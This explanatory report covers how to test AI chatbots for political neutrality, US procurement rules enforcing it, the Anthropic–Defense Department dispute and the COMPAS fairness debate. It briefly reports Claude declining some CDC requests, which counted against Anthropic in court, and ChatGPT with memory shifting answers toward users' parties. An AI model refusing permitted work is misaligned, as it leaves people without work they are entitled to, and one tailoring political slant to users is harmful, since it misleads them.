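They call this maximum equal approval. The definition needs both parts. A one-sided speech can be on the frontier, because any change that pleased its opponents would please its supporters less, but it has a large approval gap. An answer that everyone dislikes equally has no gap, but it isn't on the frontier, because another answer would please both sides more.

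If small edits can shift approval smoothly from one side to the other, the frontier is a falling curve that crosses the line of equal approval exactly once. Other measures of balance, such as the ratio of the two scores or the score of the less satisfied side, then lead to the same answer. They can lead to different answers when a tester has only a few to compare. Suppose answer A scores 0.65 and 0.60, and answer B scores 0.62 and 0.75. A has the smaller gap, but B has the higher score from its less satisfied side. Choosing A over B lowers the second side's approval by 15 points and raises the first side's by three. In the researchers' data, the choice of measure made little difference.

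To test the definition, they picked 20 issues on which people's views depend on their values, such as gun control and carbon taxes. They collected ten questions on each issue and had models write eight answers to every question. Five were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a two-sided answer that gave each position a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs.

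The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings by 7,434 Americans. Each participant gave their position on four issues, read one answer on each without knowing which model had written it, and rated how much they agreed with seven statements about the answer. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". "Strongly disagree" counts as 0, "neither" as 0.5 and "strongly agree" as 1.

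| Answer | Approval from conservatives | Approval from liberals | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini's default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama's default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Two-sided answer by GPT | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

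("Conservatives" and "liberals" here are the people on the more conservative or liberal side of each issue, whatever their party.)

Grok would pass a test that checked only for balance, since the two sides' scores differ by one point. But on 19 of the 20 issues, another answer in the study scored higher with one side and no lower with the other. The two-sided answer is just as balanced as Grok's and scores eight points higher with both sides. GPT's default would fail the balance test because liberals liked it much more than conservatives did, but usually no other answer scored higher with one side without scoring lower with the other.

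Averages also hide differences between issues. Grok's answers did better with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation, so its overall balance comes partly from opposite leans that cancel out. Someone who asks about only one issue still gets answers that lean the way Grok does on that issue.

Scores in the 0.60s measure average agreement, not the share of people who approved. A score of 0.68 is closer to "agree" than to "neither", but it could come from 72 percent of people agreeing and 28 percent having no opinion, or from 68 percent strongly agreeing and 32 percent strongly disagreeing. The definition treats these two results alike, though a government would probably find the second much harder to accept.

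Answers that took a participant's side scored about 0.75, on average only six or seven points higher than the two-sided answer in each group. When the statement was "This AI response is fair", the difference was two points or less, so people rated an answer giving only their own side about as fair as one giving both. One side's fairness ratings are therefore weak evidence of neutrality, and a tester always needs ratings from the other side too.

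### When approval should not decide

Approval is a poor guide when one side is wrong about the facts. Suppose an agency tests two replies on voter ID. The first includes the count of 31 impersonation incidents and scores 0.58 with supporters of ID laws and 0.76 with opponents. The second omits the count and scores 0.66 with supporters and 0.68 with opponents. Supporters prefer the second reply and opponents prefer the first, so if these are the only candidates, both are on the frontier. The second has maximum equal approval, although it withholds what the visitor asked for.

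Besides limiting the definition to disputes over values, Stray and colleagues reply that most real controversies, including disagreements over which sources to trust, involve values anyway. They expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would push the winning answer towards accuracy. They also reject the idea that a neutral AI shouldn't persuade anyone, because such an AI would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind.

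The limit to values doesn't solve the problem, because a useful answer about a policy contains facts. Readers can object to a misleading claim but may not notice that a fact is missing. The researchers leave the question of whether their method promotes true beliefs to future work. For now, a tester could first discard every reply that is false or omits a fact the visitor asked for, then look for maximum equal approval among the rest. Someone with relevant expertise would have to decide which replies to discard, and supporters of ID laws might still be unhappy with the chosen reply.

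Whoever designs the test also has to define the sides of each issue. Stray and colleagues did this by looking for a common survey question that captured the main disagreement. On guns, they asked whether the government should impose stricter controls or protect broad Second Amendment rights, so a gun owner who wants both has to pick one. On abortion, they grouped people who want it legal in most cases with people who want it legal in all cases, so an answer could please the larger group and annoy the smaller one without the test showing it.

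They suggest that testers could instead find the sides from data, by grouping people with similar opinions. If a tester allows three sides, for example, any like-minded group of at least a third of the population is guaranteed representation. Testers can then publicly justify including a position because enough people hold it. But someone still has to choose the number of sides, and a small group with a good argument may be left out.

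Critics of formal equality would add that treating unequal groups equally preserves the stronger group's advantage. Stray and colleagues answer that the weaker group is often a minority, and their method counts a minority's approval as heavily as the majority's. They also point out that the two sides often disagree about which has more power, and that openly favouring one would drive the other away. For example, the two in ten people who oppose photo-ID rules for voting would get half the weight. A supporter of the rules might call that unfair too, and the researchers allow for versions that weight each side by its size.

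Abortion was the hardest case, with conservatives' approval 26 points lower for the two-sided answer than for one that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14 points. Stray and colleagues argue that approval fell because people objected to including the other side at all, not because the two-sided answers were biased. Those answers always gave each side a paragraph. One participant rejected the two-sided answer on school vouchers because they thought the issue had only one side.

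This explanation seems right, but it also exposes a limit of the method. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child may think it wrong to defend abortion at all, however the paragraph is worded. The researchers treat the loss as a measure of how tempted people would be to switch to a chatbot that agrees with them. A company has to worry about that more than an agency, whose visitors have no alternative. The agency can accept the loss, but it shouldn't claim that both sides regard the answer as neutral.

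### A standard borrowed from one competitor

The definition of neutrality can favour one of the parties being tested. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's Grok writes. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, presented Grokipedia as more neutral and called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda". The audit based its definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy, partly because Grokipedia offered no alternative.

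Wikipedia's editors have worked under that policy for years, so their articles should do well when judged by it. The definition's wording may also matter politically. It asks for "significant viewpoints" in proportion and no exaggeration of "fringe views", and the choice of sources affects which views look significant and which look fringe. Musk complains that Wikipedia relies on the wrong sources, so a judge who accepts Wikipedia's idea of a good source has already sided with Wikipedia on that question.

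Four judge models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated 1,394 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about politicians on a scale from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor". They rated 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7 percent of Wikipedia's as biased. All four rated more of Grokipedia's articles as biased, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, and Wikipedia's were more favorable to those from parties that support gay rights and immigration.

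To check whether the definition had favoured Wikipedia, the researchers removed it from the instructions and reran 100 pairs. The judges gave the same label 86 percent of the time, and the direction of the bias stayed the same in 94 percent of cases, so the written definition probably didn't produce the result. The judges could still have favoured Wikipedia, because they may have learned its idea of neutrality from their training data. The audit had no human raters to compare them with, so a good next step would be to ask readers from both political sides to rate a sample of articles.

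An agency can run a similar check on a vendor's test by removing the definition or replacing it with one that the other party prefers. If the results barely change, the vendor has a good answer to the charge of bias. A sharp fall in the model's score means that the score depended largely on the original definition.

### How many raters a test needs

A test with too few raters can miss a real gap or find one that is due to chance. Suppose an agency asks n people on each side whether they approve of one reply on voter ID, yes or no, and about 65 percent approve. The standard error of the gap between the sides, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one sample to the next, is

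√(2 × 0.65 × 0.35 / n) = √(0.455 / n).

Testers usually take a gap seriously once it reaches about two standard errors. For a gap of five points to reach that threshold, the standard error can be no more than 2.5 points, so the agency needs about 730 raters a side, or nearly 1,460 in all, to test one reply. Even then, if the true gap is exactly five points, the measured gap will fall short of the threshold about half the time. To detect a gap of that size four times out of five, the agency would need roughly 1,430 raters a side.

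Larger gaps take far fewer raters to detect. About 125 a side would be enough for a 12-point gap like GPT's, whereas a one-point gap like Grok's would take about 18,200. Ratings on a five-point scale generally vary less than yes-or-no answers, so a test like PARETO can use fewer raters.

PARETO's participants read answers 29,736 times, or about 3,700 times for each of the eight kinds. That is plenty to establish GPT's lean, but probably not enough to distinguish Grok's one-point gap from zero. On any one issue, each kind of answer had about 186 readers, or 93 on each side if they split evenly. Each individual answer had only about 19. So although the definition applies to a single question, the published results are averages over many, and the study can't show which answer on abortion or gun control was the most neutral.

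A judge model avoids most of this sampling error, but it doesn't show whether people on either side would agree with the ratings.

### Setting the pass mark

Unlike China's standard, the US rules set no pass mark for neutrality, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says what score would make a model too biased to use. An agency that sets its own pass mark is likely to get some arbitrary results. If it required 95 percent on Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.1 would pass with 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fail with 94, although chance could easily explain the difference.

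As under China's standard, a high overall score can hide a total failure on one topic. If Anthropic's test divides its pairs equally among its 150 topics, a model could fail every pair on seven of them, including voter ID, and still score just over 95 percent. An agency whose chatbot answers questions about elections should set a separate pass mark for that subject.

The right pass mark also depends on how strict the judge is. The four judges in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* differed greatly in how often they called an article neutral. Here is what would have happened if an encyclopedia had needed 80 percent of its articles to be judged neutral to pass.

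| Judge model | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15% | 35% | Both fail |
| Grok | 66% | 70% | Both fail |
| Mistral | 79% | 87% | Only Wikipedia passes |
| DeepSeek | 84% | 90% | Both pass |

All four judges still put Wikipedia ahead. Comparisons seem to change less than absolute scores when the judge changes, so an agency might compare a model with a reference instead of a fixed number. PARETO's two-sided answer could serve as a reference. The rule might require the chatbot's approval to be within five points of the two-sided answer's among both liberals and conservatives, with the same raters judging both answers. Under that rule, GPT's default would pass with liberals and fail with conservatives, and Grok's would fail with both.

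### Testing what visitors will see

Developers often test a model under different conditions from those in which people use it. OpenAI's test left out web search. Anthropic ran its own models with the system prompt from its public chatbot but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It acknowledges that a system prompt can noticeably change the results.

Users' past conversations can affect the answers too. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports a Princeton study of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races, run just before the midterms. A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Asking twice let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers. Two judge models rated the slant of the answers without labels showing which were personalised.

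With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. This small shift came mostly from what the answers emphasised. It recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. A test that uses new accounts would miss the shift. The shift may not matter for a public website that keeps no record of its visitors, but it could for an assistant that an agency's staff use every day.

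CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that the researchers repeated the audit about a week after the election. This time ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, most of them favouring Democrats. The questions now asked whom the user should have voted for, and the change to the past tense may have made ChatGPT less cautious. Before the election, 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a provider of official voting information, but afterwards none did.

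Both sets of results are preliminary, but they suggest that a test result can go out of date quickly. The Energy Department's clause requires contractors to check compliance once a year, but ChatGPT's sources on voting changed in about two weeks. An agency would do better to test the chatbot as it will run on the agency's website, and to repeat the test shortly before an election and whenever the vendor changes the model, the system prompt or the sources the chatbot searches.

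## Deciding whether a disputed answer breaks the rule

A neutrality test averages over many answers, but an enforcement case can start with one person's complaint about a single answer. As of late November 2026, no agency had announced that a model broke the Unbiased AI Principles, and none was known to have refused to buy a model or terminated a contract on those grounds. Agencies and vendors usually keep their correspondence private, so a dispute could have ended without becoming public. The contract terms still show fairly well how a case would proceed and who would decide it.

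### What the government can do to a vendor

In memorandum M-26-04, Vought told agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". A material term is one important enough that breaking it can justify withholding payment or ending the contract. The aim was to support termination for default when a vendor "refuses to take corrective action in identified cases of noncompliance". Under this wording, a slanted answer supports termination for default only if someone identifies it as noncompliance and the vendor then refuses to fix it.

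The memorandum is less clear about which requirements are material. Vought referred to those in "(a) and (b)", and the nearest lists with those letters cover documents, such as the use policy and the vendor's bias evaluations. On that reading, a vendor breaks a material term by withholding its use policy but may not break one if its chatbot slants its answers. The letters could also refer to the body of the memorandum, where (a) and (b) concern contract terms on the principles. The Energy Department avoided the problem by making both the principles and the documents material.

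The False Claims Act also requires a falsehood to be material. The Act makes a company liable for up to three times the government's loss if it knowingly makes a false claim for payment, and a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that calling a requirement a condition of payment doesn't automatically make a violation of it material. A vendor that hid bad test results could be liable, but one whose chatbot gave an arguable reply about voter ID probably wouldn't be, because the law covers only knowing falsehoods.

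| Text | When the government can act | What it can do | What protects the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | The vendor refuses to correct identified noncompliance | Terminate for default | A chance to correct the problem first |
| Energy Department clause | The government "reasonably determines" that the contractor has materially failed to comply | Withhold payment, suspend functions, record the failure in performance evaluations, terminate | Written notice and a period to fix the problem |
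| GSA clause, September 2026 | At any time, for suspension; for cause, for termination with costs | Suspend use, terminate, charge the cost of removing the model | A cap on those costs at 25% of the affected order |
| Defense Department templates | An output appears to break the principles | Demand a response, then treat an uncorrected violation as a breach of a material term | 15 business days to respond |

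The GSA clause gives officials the most freedom. According to FedScoop, the list of things the government may assess automatically ends with "other factors determined by the Government", so an agency can test for something not named in the contract. Failing such a test isn't necessarily a breach, since the contractor promised only reasonable efforts towards accuracy. But the government "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time", even without a breach. The June draft had allowed suspension only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which implied that there had to be a performance issue.

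The 25 percent cap limits what a contractor owes for decommissioning (removing its model) after a termination for cause. The executive order had directed agencies to charge vendors for this but set no limit. If an agency ends a $2 million order for cause and spends $700,000 removing the chatbot, the contractor owes at most $500,000 and the agency pays the other $200,000.

The June draft contained two further protections. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the government could keep its benchmarks secret only until it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), contractors would have received written notice and a chance to fix the problem before a termination for cause. FedScoop's account of the final text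 mentions neither protection.

### One complaint, step by step

Suppose the chatbot belongs to the Federal Voting Assistance Program, a Defense Department office that helps troops and Americans abroad vote. A visitor who supports photo-ID laws reads the sample reply about 31 impersonation incidents. She complains that "very rare" is slanted and that the reply leaves out GAO's caveat about unreported cases.

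Vought required agencies to create a way for "agency users" to report violations, but that term seems to mean staff. The visitor can write to the office or use the vendor's feedback channel, which the memorandum allows to be a general inbox. Whoever reads her message decides whether to pass it on, with only her account and perhaps a transcript as evidence. The rules give her no way to object if it goes no further.

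If the complaint reaches the right people, the office's staff look into it and the contracting officer decides whether to act. No independent evaluator takes part unless the agency brings one in. The evidence is the reply, the vendor's documents and any tests the agency runs. A careful official would consider each part of the complaint separately. The count is accurate and "very rare" is fair, so the missing caveat is the visitor's best point. It concerns truth-seeking more than neutrality, because it is about acknowledging uncertainty.

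The official should also find out whether the reply is typical. She could put the question to the chatbot 200 times, half in a supporter's wording and half in an opponent's. If GAO's caveat appears in 60 of the 100 replies to supporters and 20 of the 100 replies to opponents, the chatbot gives the two groups different information. If it appears in about 5 of each, the chatbot treats them alike but usually omits the caveat. She would need this kind of evidence under the Energy Department's clause, which requires remediation only of "systematic" bias and correction of "repeated or systemic" inaccuracies. The Defense Department's procedure seems to allow a notice over a single output.

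The contracting officer then sends the vendor a written notice. MeriTalk reports that the notice concerns an apparent violation and that the vendor has 15 business days to respond, so the vendor can argue its case before the department decides. MeriTalk describes no role for anyone else, so an opponent of ID laws who thought the original reply was fine would probably never hear of the notice.

The vendor might defend the reply by citing the research on impersonation, or argue that omitting one caveat doesn't amount to manipulation. A company that developed its own model can support its defence with training records and test results. A reseller may have much less evidence, because it has only three weeks to get an explanation from a developer that has no contract with the government.

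A simple correction would be to add an instruction to the system prompt to mention GAO's caveat, which would answer the visitor's best point and improve the reply. But it would be just as easy to tell the chatbot to drop the count or decline the question. The vendor wants to keep its contract and the official wants to close the case, so neither has much reason to defend the statistic. A supporter of easier voting could then complain that the chatbot withholds facts, but her complaint would go to the same inbox.

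The government also decides whether the correction is good enough. Under the Energy Department's clause, the contractor must submit an "acceptable" plan and carry it out at no extra cost. If it fails to do so in time, the department can suspend the affected function, such as answers about election law, and leave the rest of the chatbot running. The department can also record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluation, which other agencies consult when they choose vendors, so the company could lose later contracts over a dispute about one chatbot.

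Termination should be rare if officials follow the memorandum, since most vendors would rather edit a system prompt than lose a contract. The greater risk is that officials will apply the terms inconsistently. Lyskawa (2026) reports that the Defense Department's guidance contains broad language that could be applied unevenly and so deter smaller companies from competing. Small vendors are less able than large ones to afford to contest a notice, so they may just delete whatever the official disliked.

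### Where a vendor can appeal, and who can't

A vendor that loses the argument can appeal under ordinary procurement law, which Congress wrote long before there were chatbots.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract claim | The company that holds the contract | Withheld payment, termination, charges for decommissioning | The contracting officer, then a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims |
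| Bid protest | An actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest | The terms of a solicitation, or the choice of winner | The agency, GAO or the Court of Federal Claims |
| Suit in a federal district court | Anyone with a concrete injury that a court can remedy | Unconstitutional or otherwise unlawful agency action | A federal judge |

Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, the vendor first submits its claim to the contracting officer, often the same official who sent the notice. After the officer's final decision, the vendor has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The Armed Services Board hears Defense Department cases, and a civilian board hears those of most other agencies. The judges consider the evidence afresh, and the government has to prove that a default justified the termination. A board would therefore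 have to decide for itself what "neutral" required of the reply, perhaps with expert witnesses on each side.

A vendor that wins usually gets money rather than its contract back. If a board finds that a termination for default was wrong, the board normally treats it as a termination for convenience, which doesn't require the government to allege any fault. The agency could also have terminated for convenience from the start, or let the contract expire. In either case nobody would have to prove that the chatbot was biased, and the public might never learn that a complaint about voter ID was the reason.

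A bid protest challenges how an agency makes a purchase, so neither GAO nor the court will use one to decide whether a vendor's chatbot broke an existing contract. A company that thinks a neutrality requirement is too vague must generally protest before offers are due. A losing bidder could protest after the award, for example if the agency required bias tests but accepted a winner that supplied none. GAO normally rules within 100 days, and agencies nearly always follow its nonbinding recommendations.

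A developer whose model reaches the agency through a reseller usually can't bring a contract claim, because it has no contract with the government. It has to persuade the reseller to bring one on its behalf. The reseller may prefer to offer the agency another company's model.

The visitor has even less recourse. She has no contract and made no bid, and the executive order contains the usual clause denying anyone a right to enforce it in court. A court would also ask what concrete harm the reply did her. She could write to her member of Congress, or request a correction under the Information Quality Act, a 2000 law that requires agencies to let affected people seek correction of information they publish. But a federal appeals court held in 2006 that the act gives people no enforceable right to accurate information, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's reply counts as information the agency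 has published.

### The constitutional arguments

No court appears to have ruled on whether the neutrality rules are constitutional. The First Amendment limits the government's control of private speech, so the answer depends on whose speech a chatbot's reply counts as and how much the government's conditions cover.

The government's best argument is that the speech is its own. An agency that hires a company to write a leaflet can decide what the leaflet says, and a reply on the agency's website looks similar. If the agency could print "photo ID is a good idea", it can presumably also require a reply that takes neither side.

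The government also has an argument if the reply counts as the vendor's speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that barred federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion, on the grounds that the government was entitled to define the programme it was paying for. Lawfare applied the same reasoning in 2025 and concluded that the executive order is likely constitutional, because its principles work as product specifications and apply only to models the government buys.

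*NEA v. Finley* (1998) helps the government answer the complaint that its terms are vague. Congress had told the National Endowment for the Arts to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants, and the Supreme Court upheld the instruction. The Court reasoned that imprecise criteria matter less when the government is spending money than when it is punishing people. "Ideological dogmas" might therefore be too vague for a law against private chatbots but acceptable in a government contract.

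The main counter-argument rests on *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (*AOSI*, 2013). Congress required groups that took US money to fight HIV/AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it also governed what the groups said outside the funded programme. A developer could argue that it can't afford to maintain separate models for the government and the public, so the contract in effect dictates what its public chatbot says. Lawfare describes two versions of this argument. In one, the chatbot's output is the developer's own speech. In the other, the public has a right to receive that output without government interference.

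Lawfare replied that the order covers only intentional judgements and that vendors can comply through disclosure. It said such judgements mostly come from later training, which a developer can vary between customers. These arguments are weaker against the Energy Department's clause, which also covers unintended slant and doesn't accept disclosure in place of neutrality. But Anthropic already makes separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers, so at least one large company can maintain two versions, although a smaller one might not be able to.

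Critics can also argue that the rules discriminate by viewpoint. DEI is the only dogma the order names, and in *Finley* the Court left open a challenge to officials who use subjective criteria to penalise disfavoured views. An official who rejects a reply that attributes an ID gap to systemic racism, but accepts one that denies any such cause, appears to discriminate by viewpoint. The government may favour a viewpoint in its own speech, though, so the objection is stronger where the agency isn't really speaking, for instance if it supplies an AI assistant that scientists use to review research.

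In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that a New York financial regulator had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views on guns. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. A notice about one reply under one contract is very different from that kind of pressure. The case would be much more similar if an official hinted that a company would lose all its federal work unless its public chatbot changed its answers about voter ID.

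The government also can't use contracts to punish a company for unrelated speech. Lawfare mentions a trash hauler who lost his county contract after criticising local officials. A vendor would probably do better to challenge a particular decision on grounds like these than to attack the rules as a whole. The rules mostly describe a product, but emails and public statements can show why an official made a particular decision.

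### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The closest thing to a test of these arguments is a dispute over limits on the use of Claude, in which nobody accused Anthropic of breaking the neutrality rules. The facts come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In fall 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

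On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger government systems. He also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. On February 27, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in a post and ordered every agency to stop using its technology. The executive order on neutrality also has "woke" in its title, but Trump's complaint in the post was about the company's terms of service.

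Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results within a month. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California case with EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute and others.

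| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defense supply chains | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
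| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin granted summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the important facts weren't in dispute. She found the government's reasons inconsistent with its conduct. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and the department kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that the California court issued a permanent injunction.

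The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, was far more willing to defer to the department. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had shown it could enforce contractual limits by training them into the model, so the department could reasonably worry that a defense system would "fail to engage" as expected. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the majority had left contractors to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

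The two courts also treated Claude's refusals differently. In the California case, the government relied on the ordinary commercial Claude having declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix this and that nothing showed the agency was dissatisfied. The D.C. Circuit counted refusals of government requests in the department's favour, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that Anthropic had later resolved them.

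Both courts agree that the government may choose its suppliers, and Lin described the department as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". A vendor that rejects a neutrality term can therefore expect to lose the contract and will probably have no constitutional claim. Its position improves if officials go further, as they did when they barred defense contractors from any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. Even then, the vendor needs evidence of why officials acted. Anthropic had public posts, emails and an undisputed account of a meeting with the secretary. A vendor would probably have much less evidence if an agency quietly declined to renew its contract.

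The D.C. Circuit's decision may matter less to a civilian agency, because the court's reasoning depends on national security and M-26-04 exempts national security systems. However, National Law Review interprets the ruling as covering any supplier whose actions could limit functions the government considers operationally necessary, even if the supplier intends no harm. A company that trains its model to decline certain political requests might fit that description. Applying a security law to a chatbot on a voting website would require a very broad reading, but Henderson's dissent suggests that the majority has already read the law too broadly.

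On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the petition was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court or the department changes it, the designation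 stays in force, and defense contractors have to keep Claude out of the work it covers.

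## What earlier disputes over public-sector algorithms showed

Governments have argued for about ten years over whether other kinds of algorithm are fair. "Fair" raised much the same problem as "neutral", because people could test for it in several ways and get different results. The best-known case is a score that US courts use to predict crime.

### One risk score, two verdicts

COMPAS is a commercial program that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Judges use its predictions when deciding whom to release before trial, whom to send to drug treatment and how long a sentence should be. In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*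 that the tool was about equally accurate for black and white defendants, but that its mistakes were very different for the two groups. The error rates below come from *fair test.ipynb*, a notebook that recalculates ProPublica's results.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who did reoffend, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
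| Of those rated medium or high risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing for either race, since about six in ten of the people who got one reoffended, whether they were black or white.

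Both were right, because they were answering different questions. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how many people with that score reoffend, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to classify him as dangerous anyway. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that things looked very different to defendants whom the tool had wrongly classified.

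ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS had flaws, but they don't explain away the racial gap in error rates that it reported. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters had built their dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake affects Northpointe's figures more than ProPublica's, because the share of high scorers who reoffend depends heavily on the overall reoffending rate. Correcting it barely changed the two error rates. Critics also thought the reporters had set the threshold for "high risk" too low by counting every score above 4. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) tried a cutoff of 7 and still found a large gap.

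### Why no score could pass both tests

Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that Northpointe couldn't have fixed the problem without giving up the property it was defending. Her argument needs four quantities, each measured within one racial group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
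- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool rated high risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend whom the tool rated low risk.

Take a group of N people. Of these, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

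FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Northpointe's standard, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, requires the same positive predictive value (PPV) in each group. ProPublica's standard, error rate balance, requires the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same false negative rate (FNR). If PPV and FNR are equal between the groups but the base rate p differs, then by the equation the FPRs must differ too. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people.

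| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correct flags (65% of them) | 325 | 260 |
| Wrong flags (two for every three correct ones) | 217 | 173 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The calculation in this example involved no prejudice and treated both groups the same. The base rates in the Broward data were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so such a gap had to appear somewhere. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, but neither is likely in a criminal court.

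A developer can choose which equality to give up. The developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 29 percent and keep PPV at 60 percent, but the tool would then miss 57 percent of that group's reoffenders instead of 35 percent. If the developer could match both error rates at the second group's level, 69 percent of the flags in the first group would be correct, against 60 percent in the second. A judge would then have to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race, which Northpointe's standard rules out. Chouldechova thinks that giving up equal PPV may still be the best choice in some cases, since letting PPV differ slightly between the groups allows a wide range of error rates.

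She argues that the error rates matter because of how courts use the score. If everyone with a high score got the harsher penalty, a black defendant who wouldn't have reoffended would be about 1.9 times as likely to get it as a white defendant who wouldn't have. Differences in criminal history explain only part of this. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a high score among defendants who didn't reoffend were still 1.72 times as great for black defendants as for white ones.

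The errors would rank differently if a high score brought help rather than punishment. Federal probation officers use a different score to decide who needs support, so the people who lose out are those wrongly rated low risk. Even someone who accepts ProPublica's general approach therefore has to know how an agency will use a score before deciding which error matters most. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Her equation can show that two definitions of fairness conflict, but an official still has to choose between them.

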